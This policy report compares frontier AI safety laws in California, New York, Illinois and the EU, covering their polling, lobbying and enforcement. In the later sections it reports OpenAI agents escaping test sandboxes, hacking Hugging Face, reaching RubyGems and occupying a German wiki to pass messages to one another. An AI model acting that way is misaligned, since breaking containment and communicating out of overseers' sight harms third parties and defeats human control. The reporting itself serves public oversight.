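Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 in 2024. According to The Verge's report on the bill's veto, it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune (adapt from an existing model with further training). Developers would have had to test whether these models could help cause a disaster, such as a pandemic or a major cyberattack, and keep the ability to shut them down. Outside firms would have audited the developers' safety practices every year, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that the governor and legislature would have appointed a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models to provide oversight.

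The attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused catastrophic harm. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, describes this as strict liability, which normally means that a company must pay for harm it causes, however careful it was. The final bill was milder because it required developers to take reasonable care.

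Pollsters got opposite answers about SB 1047. The *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), by AIPI, a think tank that favours AI regulation, told respondents about the bill's safety tests and its liability for developers who had not taken appropriate precautions. It then gave supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents' worry that such laws would hit small and open-source developers hardest. Support was 59 per cent and opposition 20 per cent. AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reported that 64 per cent of voters who worked in the technology industry supported the bill.

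The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, published its own results in the *August 2024 Statewide Survey Polling Memo* (2024), with 28 per cent in support and 46 per cent opposed. In its question, the Chamber told respondents that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state. The Chamber told The American Prospect that this wording came directly from the bill. But the bill would not have covered most small startups, because few could have spent $100 million on training a model.

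AIPI then wrote a new question with Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI. More than six in ten voters supported the bill, about two and a half times as many as opposed it, according to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. This is the best of the polls because one of the bill's critics helped to word it. Most people had probably never heard of SB 1047, however, so all these polls measure reactions to a description that respondents had just been given. The Chamber's poll also found that 51 per cent thought AI safety was better handled at federal level and 25 per cent at state level, so some Californians may have liked the bill's contents but wanted Congress to pass them.

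The bill split people who usually agree. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and Hollywood actors and unions among its supporters, and Google, Meta and the Democratic members of Congress Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna among its opponents. OpenAI also opposed it. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the risks were "hypothetical". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would stifle open-source AI, and Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener accused the firm and the startup investor Y Combinator of making inaccurate statements about the bill. Anthropic lobbied for changes that would have weakened the bill but ended up on the list of supporters.

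Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model and would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

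Addressing the complaint about small models would take a wider law, while addressing the complaint about basic functions would take a narrower one. Neither complaint fully explains the veto, because a year later Newsom signed a law that also covers only very large models and applies regardless of how customers use them. The main difference was how much the law required of the companies.

### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

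After the veto, Newsom set up the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a panel of experts, to propose a framework. The panel recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies design and disclose their own safety measures and the state checks their claims. Wiener already had a new bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and public computing, which the Senate had approved 37–0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). In July 2025 he rewrote it based on the panel's advice (Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it that September.

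The table compares the two bills. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 computing operations as Biden's order.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Those whose models cost over $100 million to train or $10 million to fine-tune | Those that train models with over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
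| Safety testing | Compulsory | Companies publish a framework describing their own tests |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut models down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Liability | The attorney general could sue over catastrophic harm | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's own duties |
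| Public body | Board of Frontier Models | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected if their job involves safety risks |

SB 53 omits the shutdown requirement, the audits and the liability for harm, which were the parts of SB 1047 that could have stopped a company or cost it serious money. It mostly requires companies to publish information and keep their word. Wiener's office said that SB 53 turned the companies' voluntary commitments into law. The law is stronger than Britain's arrangement or the White House's "morally binding" promises, because a Californian company that publishes a safety framework and ignores it can be fined. But a company can limit its obligations by promising little, and it can rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

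Late amendments weakened the bill further. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* described how the amendments reduced the number of employees the law protects. These employees can sue an employer that punishes them and recover their legal fees, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. An engineer outside the safety team who spots a danger must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of law-breaking.

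### New York copies California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. The bill as first passed was stronger than California's law. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The industry's super PACs later spent heavily to defeat the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores.

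After the technology industry lobbied New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, she asked for a weaker version of the act. She signed the act on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, as Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* explained. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says it closely follows California's law in many respects.

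The amendments dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. They also changed the test for which developers face the heaviest duties from spending on computing to annual revenue above $500 million, the same threshold as in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For the smallest company above that threshold, the maximum fine fell from 6 per cent of annual revenue to 0.6 per cent. Canada's Bill C-34 would allow penalties of 3 per cent.

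New York's law is still tougher than California's in two ways. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can write rules under it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department can therefore fill gaps as models change without going back to the legislature. It has long experience inspecting banks but less inspecting software. However, the law does not protect whistleblowers, and private citizens cannot sue under it.

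### Illinois adds audits

Illinois passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in May 2026. The vote was 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, according to *Illinois SB 315 frontier AI audits* (2026), a blog post that cites NBC News. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The law copies much of the California and New York laws, including the revenue threshold and New York's fines. Unlike those laws, it also requires an annual audit by an independent firm from 1 January 2028.

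The audits revive part of what California gave up. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that the auditors will check whether a company follows its own published framework. They won't judge whether the framework is good enough, so a careful company with a strict framework could fail its audit while a careless one with a vague framework passes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law sets rules on the auditors' competence and conflicts of interest and on publishing their reports. Making the findings public gives auditors less freedom to please the companies that pay them.

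Illinois also went further on whistleblowers. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting system, tell employees every month what has happened to their reports, and summarise the reports for their directors every quarter.

Legislators estimated that the three states account for about 40 per cent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) of Capitol News Illinois. Companies generally release the same model nationwide, so the strictest of the three laws may in practice set the standard for the rest. For example, a developer that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours gains little by waiting the 15 days that California allows.

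### What part did public fear play?

California allows a fairly close comparison between two bills. The same senator wrote both, the same governor decided on them a year apart, and the public was about equally worried each time. In most polls a majority supported SB 1047, the stronger bill, but Newsom vetoed it. One of its sponsors published a statement headed *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). SB 1047 would have become law if public support had decided the matter.

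Company consent explains the difference better. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* reported that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and Meta called it a step towards the kind of regulation it supported. OpenAI opposed the bill, as did industry groups such as the Chamber of Progress. But by the time Illinois acted, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported a bill with compulsory audits, according to a news summary, *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third‑party audits of frontier AI*. Large developers may have preferred similar state laws to a patchwork of different ones, and they already published safety frameworks voluntarily.

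A few legislators and small campaign groups supplied the content of these laws. Wiener spent two years on the subject, and Bores has a degree in computer science. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, which in California means they proposed the bill and helped develop it. Without these legislators and groups, worried voters would have had no bill to support. The expert panel then gave Newsom a reason to sign a law he could present as different from the one he had vetoed.

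The lack of a federal law gave the states both a reason and an opportunity to act. Newsom's signing statement called SB 53 a blueprint for others "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", as quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Congress had also just refused to override state AI laws.

The timing suggests that a scare did not produce these laws. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, ten days after Pritzker signed the last of the three. The legislators acted on forecasts, which is unusual. Canada wrote its chatbot duties after Tumbler Ridge, and Britain enforced its deepfake ban after the Grok scandal.

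Fear probably helped the bills by making them hard to oppose in public. In GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations* (2026), at least 82 per cent of Massachusetts voters said, when asked directly, that AI without safeguards could create serious risks, such as large cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. In the same poll, 61 per cent used AI tools at least monthly.

But people seldom raise these worries first. The Dallas Express headlined its report on an Emerson College poll of Californian voters *AI Job Losses Loom Large for 63% of Voters*. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, reported in *Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI Laws* that 93 per cent of voters were concerned about children seeing highly sexualised AI-made content. SB 53 covers dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over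 $1 billion in damage. It does nothing about jobs, and California has separate laws on children's use of companion chatbots and on privacy. Voters' fear of AI therefore helped to pass laws about a danger that most of them rank below others, partly because a few well-prepared legislators cared about it.

### The law's first year

There is little public evidence of how SB 53 works in practice. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI disputed this and blamed ambiguous wording in its own safety framework. The dispute points to a weakness in holding companies to their own promises, because a company can also interpret what it promised. No fine under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026.

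The Hugging Face hack was a much bigger test, and the law did not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained that companies must report only incidents that kill or injure somebody or cause catastrophic harm. The law also excludes safety evaluations, which OpenAI was running when its agents escaped. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The chair of the hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

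Other incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also fell outside it. The public learned about them only when companies or reporters disclosed them. Even reports under SB 53 go to the state, not the public, so nobody outside government can tell whether the office has received any. The office's first anonymised summary is due in 2027.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the bill would have required annual audits by now. OpenAI instead chose its outside investigators and set the limits of their work, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Khanna told Mission Local that he did not regret opposing the bill and that Congress should regulate AI instead.

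California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued it on 16 November under older laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

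The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single breach. A court might count far more violations, such as one for every user OpenAI misled. Court orders on how OpenAI runs its tests would matter more to the company than the penalties.

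The hack led OpenAI and Newsom to change their positions. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law it had opposed. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. He has also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

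In November, Newsom's administration published recommendations that go beyond SB 1047 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under them, the state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. It could also order an emergency shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help. Most of this would need a new law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

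### Too weak or too burdensome?

The events of 2026 support the view that the laws are too weak. Before SB 53 took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the attorney general must depend on the press, whistleblowers and his own suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) called the law foundational but limited.

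SB 53's threshold of 10^26 computing operations leaves another gap. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that better methods could produce dangerous models below the threshold, and that the law would not cover models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A company that has trained one model above the threshold remains covered, but it need not publish the report required at release for models below it. From 2027 the California Department of Technology must review the law's thresholds every year.

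Businesses' strongest case was against SB 1047. The Chamber of Commerce welcomed the veto, and CalChamber (2024) said that the bill would have stifled innovation and put the state's lead in AI at risk. Liability for harm that other people cause with a model could discourage developers from releasing it openly, since they can't control it afterwards. The case against SB 53 is weaker, because the law spares small companies and its maximum fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's revenue. Trade groups had better grounds for concern in Illinois, where they warned about liability, open-source work and the standards auditors would use. Auditing frontier models is a new field, and rushing to create a market for audits could produce expensive reports that give false reassurance.

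Advocates of SB 53 reply that a law has to start somewhere. In *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and twelve co-authors argue that governments risk locking in bad policies if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait, and that making companies disclose information helps with both problems. But disclosure helps only if the information arrives, and in its first year SB 53 did not require a report on the incident legislators could have learned the most from.

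### The state laws on the five questions

| Question | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in statute? | Yes, in force since January 2026 | Yes, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes, takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Does an independent body have powers? | The attorney general can seek fines; nobody can test or stop a model | A state office can write rules and the attorney general can seek fines; nobody can stop a model | The attorney general can seek fines; private auditors will check compliance; nobody can stop a model |
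| Does that body have money and staff? | Existing agencies; the attorney general planned to hire AI specialists | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Existing agencies; companies hire the auditors |
| Has it survived a change of government or attempted repeal? | It has survived federal attempts to override state laws; a new governor arrives in January 2027 | Hochul weakened it before it took effect | Not tested |
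| Has anyone used it? | No public fine; incident reports are confidential | Not yet; registration of developers has opened | Not yet |

These laws do better on the first question than anything Britain or the federal government has on frontier models, but the powers they grant are weaker than their legal status. California's attorney general can punish a company for breaking its promises, but he had to use a general consumer law to sue over the most serious AI incident so far. New York's office has the best prospects of the three because it can tighten its rules as it learns. Its weak point is that the state government can rewrite the law at the industry's request, as a governor has already shown.

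## The European Union: a law proposed before ChatGPT, then partly postponed

The European Union can stop a developer from releasing a dangerous AI model. California, New York and Illinois cannot, though they can fine a developer for breaking its own safety promises. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to test the most capable models, keep them off the market in all 27 member countries and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue. These powers come from the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In July 2026 the EU postponed another large part of the law, about a week before that part was due to apply.

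### A law meant to build trust

Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation on AI in July 2019, as a candidate for president of the European Commission. In February 2020 her Commission argued in a white paper that lack of trust, along with too little investment and too few skills, was a main obstacle to wider use of AI in Europe. It expected rules to give people the confidence to use AI and to make clear to companies what they could sell. The Commission concluded that Europe needed a binding law, whereas Canadian ministers, who made much the same diagnosis in 2026, relied mostly on training and voluntary certificates.

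European polls did not show mass fear at the time. In the Commission's 2017 Eurobarometer opinion survey, 61 per cent of Europeans had a positive view of robots and AI, although 88 per cent thought these technologies needed careful management. Replies to the white paper's public consultation were more critical. Of the roughly 1,200 people and organisations that answered, 42 per cent wanted a new law on AI and another 33 per cent thought existing laws might need changes. But these respondents chose to take part, so their answers are a poor guide to what most Europeans thought.

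National leaders were also interested in growth. In October 2020 they asked the Commission for ways to increase investment in AI and for a clear definition of high-risk systems, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release and eight months before the earlier of the two Ipsos surveys that showed the jump in nervousness.

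The proposal also suited companies that sell in several countries. Without an EU law, each of the 27 member states might have written its own, and a firm selling hiring software in Germany and Spain would have had to follow two sets of rules. American companies ask Congress to override state laws for a similar reason.

The Commission borrowed its method from EU law on products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Before selling such a product, a manufacturer has to show that it meets safety requirements and put the CE mark on it. Officials and companies had decades of experience with this system. It works best for products with a known purpose, which became a problem once ChatGPT appeared.

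### Four levels of risk

The Act sorts AI systems by how much harm their use could do.

- **Banned uses** include manipulating people in harmful ways, exploiting the vulnerable, and scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment.
- **High-risk uses** are legal under conditions. They include software that screens job applicants, marks exams, decides who gets credit or welfare benefits, or helps the police, as well as AI that controls the safety of a product such as a lift. Developers must test for risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and let a human oversee the system.
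- **Uses that could deceive people** carry a duty of openness. A chatbot has to tell users that it is not human, and companies have to label deepfakes.
- **Everything else**, such as spam filters and most video games, carries almost no new duties.

Most developers of high-risk software would check their own compliance, much as many manufacturers already do. An outside body would have to check only some systems, mainly in biometrics and in products that already need an outside check.

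### What ChatGPT changed

The 2021 proposal classified a system by its intended purpose, but a general-purpose model does not have one. The same model can write a birthday poem and screen job applications. National governments noticed this gap before most of the public did. After months of drafting, they agreed their common position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. It extended some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems and left the details to the Commission.

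The European Parliament went further. In March 2023 thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. A dozen members of Parliament working on the Act replied in April by promising rules for such models. On 14 June the Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It wanted developers of large general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks, register the models in an EU database and summarise the copyrighted material they used in training.

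In November 2023, with negotiations close to their end, France, Germany and Italy resisted and proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France was home to Mistral AI and Germany to Aleph Alpha, two young companies that hoped to compete with OpenAI. The three governments argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an argument similar to one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 a year later.

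Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The three governments obtained a code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, but the penalties remained. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

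ChatGPT therefore led legislators to add a chapter to a law that was already well under way. Public nervousness rose in many countries during the same months and may have contributed to this addition, but the open letter and the reply to it suggest that alarm among researchers and legislators mattered at least as much.

### What Europeans tell pollsters

The strictest AI law in the West covers some of the Western publics least worried about AI. Spaniards had the most favourable view of AI in YouGov's August 2025 poll, with 37 per cent positive and 21 per cent negative. In Britain and the United States, about 25 per cent were positive and 38 or 39 per cent negative. In Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, 23 to 38 per cent of 18-to-29-year-olds worried about AI's effect on their future careers, compared with 40 to 49 per cent in the four English-speaking countries.

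Eurobarometer found little sign of growing alarm. In its spring 2024 survey, 62 per cent of Europeans viewed robots and AI at work positively, and 84 per cent thought AI there needed careful management to protect privacy and transparency. The 2017 question was not limited to work, so the results are only roughly comparable. Ipsos found rising nervousness during part of this period, but it asked about AI products and services rather than AI at work.

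Germany provides the most detailed evidence on who supports regulation. The polling company Forsa telephoned 1,506 people for the German government on 26–28 June 2023, less than two weeks after the Parliament's vote, and asked whether there should be legal requirements for AI. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed the answers with a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers help to predict which others. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought the EU's planned rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough, and on which parties they favoured. Whether people had heard of the EU's rules depended mainly on whether they looked for information about AI.

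The link with party preference differs from the result in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, where left-right ideology made no difference. The two surveys measured politics differently, and the German one took place while the Act was in the news. A single survey also cannot establish causes, and Cremaschi and colleagues assumed in advance that politics shapes views on AI and not the reverse. Still, their result suggests that by mid-2023 some Germans were judging a particular law rather than expressing a general wish for rules.

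### The Digital Omnibus

The political mood in Brussels changed after the Act became law. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, and listed the EU's technology rules among the burdens on its companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act, but the Commission refused.

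Less than five months later, the European Commission proposed a delay of its own in its *Digital Omnibus on AI*, dated 19 November 2025. The proposal was one of ten packages meant to simplify EU law on subjects from agriculture to chemicals. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), all ten followed a request from national leaders.

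The Parliament approved the omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The law took effect on 27 July. The law firm Garrigues' bulletin *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* noted that it was published at the last minute. The table gives the old and new dates.

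| Part of the Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on tools for sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | None | 2 December 2026 |
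| High-risk rules for hiring, education, credit, migration and similar uses | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

People who cannot avoid AI lose most from the delay. From August 2026, the high-risk rules would have protected job applicants when employers used software to screen their CVs. Applicants will now wait another 16 months for that protection, though data-protection and anti-discrimination law still apply in the meantime.

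The omnibus also changed what the Act requires. Companies once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now need only take measures to support that understanding. A narrower definition of "safety component" puts fewer products in the high-risk category. Machinery makers are exempt from direct application of the Act, although the Commission can write equivalent rules into machinery law, as Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) explained.

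Legislators removed some of the Commission's concessions. They set fixed dates for the delay, which the Commission had tied to the readiness of technical standards, and cut the extra time for marking AI-made content from six months to three. They also restored the duty to register a system that its developer considers exempt from the high-risk rules. Without that register, a regulator would have had trouble finding developers who had wrongly exempted themselves.

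The Grok scandal that had moved British ministers to act also led to the new bans. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans companies from selling AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general image tools if such images are a foreseeable result and the company has not taken reasonable precautions. The ban on child abuse images works the same way. The regulation also postponed protection against biased hiring software.

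### Why the EU delayed

The official reason for the postponement, given in the preamble to the omnibus, was that late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and testing bodies had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This was a real difficulty, because a company that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the law, while a company without one has to guess what "appropriate" data quality means.

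The late standards justify a delay, but not a narrower definition of safety components or a weaker duty to train staff. Worries about competitiveness explain those changes better, and they also explain why the Commission gave in to a request it had rejected in July. The ten omnibus packages show that these worries went far beyond AI.

The influence of American pressure is harder to establish. Vice-President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation of AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, and Trump later threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. The Next Web reported another tariff threat after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July 2026, but by then the Parliament and national governments had approved the omnibus. The law firm Steptoe noted that the omnibus did not defer the rules on general-purpose models, which matter most to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.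 If the EU had been acting mainly to please Washington, it would probably have postponed those rules first. The companies that asked for a pause in 2025 were also largely European.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes its escalating powers. The Office can demand documents from any developer. If the documents are not enough, or if its panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the danger or, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

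The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing to provide information or access can cost up to 1 per cent or €7.5 million. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion, while California can fine it at most $1 million for one breach of SB 53.

Unlike Schiff's MONITOR Act, the EU law lets developers release a model without a regulator's permission. They must assess the risks themselves, and the office can step in if they do this badly. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

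Staffing is the AI Office's weak point. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández, June 2026) reported that the office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. The Commission then announced 38 more, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). Even if all 38 joined the safety unit, it would have about half of the 160 staff that the think tank Pour Demain had recommended as a minimum for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that the EU also plans to expand its capacity to test models by 2027. Britain's institute has more experience with testing but cannot compel anyone.

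The office is independent of the industry but not of politics. Virkkunen is responsible for both policing AI companies and helping Europe's technology firms grow. Critics objected to the same double role in Canada's AIDA. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, so fining an American developer could lead to a tariff on European cars.

### The first test: OpenAI and Anthropic

Before August 2026 the office could only ask for access to models. OpenAI offered it, but Anthropic was slower. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Anthropic, citing short notice, had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. A Commission spokesman said the office would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began. In June, after months of requests, Anthropic agreed to share the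 model. The approaching deadline may have helped persuade the company, although it was also sharing Mythos with other organisations.

The powers began 17 days after Hugging Face disclosed that it had been hacked. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) and covered security, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Euractiv had earlier reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act. The hack fell below California's reporting threshold.

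Other incidents showed that the reporting duty has gaps too. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* described how OpenAI's agents had occupied a disused German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. Two days later, according to Euronews (2026), the Commission said it had received a formal report but did not say when. The Commission also acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to report a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software.

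The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that a wiki full of machine-written posts fits neither category neatly. A company could conclude in good faith that it did not have to report agents secretly exchanging messages, though regulators would probably want to hear about such behaviour before it did any damage.

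KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported that on 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was time for developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. The office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more, because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that the general requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in test environments they cannot break out of.

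Some reports already called this an investigation. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

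The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not cover the hacks. They occurred during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment of sale. But the Commission says a developer's duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its first large training run. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials, and these agents were never supposed to leave the laboratory.

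The law's purpose favors the Commission, because a duty to prevent loss of control would mean little if it began only after the dangerous stage had passed. But the wording of the exemption may favor the companies, and a court could well follow that wording. If it did, the EU would have the same gap in its coverage of safety tests as California.

A decision could take years. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023, four months after X's main duties under the EU's online-platform law began, and fined it €120 million two years later. At that pace, a case opened in December 2026 would end in late 2028. The office could act faster by accepting binding commitments from a company, such as a commitment to give test models no internet access.

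### Has the Act changed trust or use?

The day after enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) said the Act was giving people and businesses "greater confidence in the technology". One day was too short to measure such an effect. Polls from earlier years cannot show whether the Act raised confidence, because the calmer mood in Western Europe also appears in Ipsos surveys from before the Act became law.

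The German survey gives a reason to expect little effect on the public. Its respondents mostly learned of the EU's rules by looking for information on AI, and people who are wary of AI but not interested in it may never hear that a law protects them. They might notice a label on a deepfake, but most will never see an AI Office request for documents.

Figures on use do not show a clear effect of the Act either. The share of EU firms with at least ten staff that used AI rose from 8 per cent in 2023 to 13.5 per cent in 2024 and 20 per cent in 2025. Most of the Act did not yet apply, so its rules can hardly have caused the rise, though companies may have welcomed knowing what was coming. The rise also counts against the claim that the coming Act scared companies away from AI. Apple and Meta held back AI features in Europe in 2024, but they blamed competition law and data-protection law.

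Researchers will have a better opportunity after December 2027, when the high-risk rules start to apply to hiring and credit. They could compare how employers in the EU and in Britain or Switzerland use screening software before and after that date. The comparison would be stronger if regulators in some member countries started work later than those in others, which seems likely.

### The EU on the five questions

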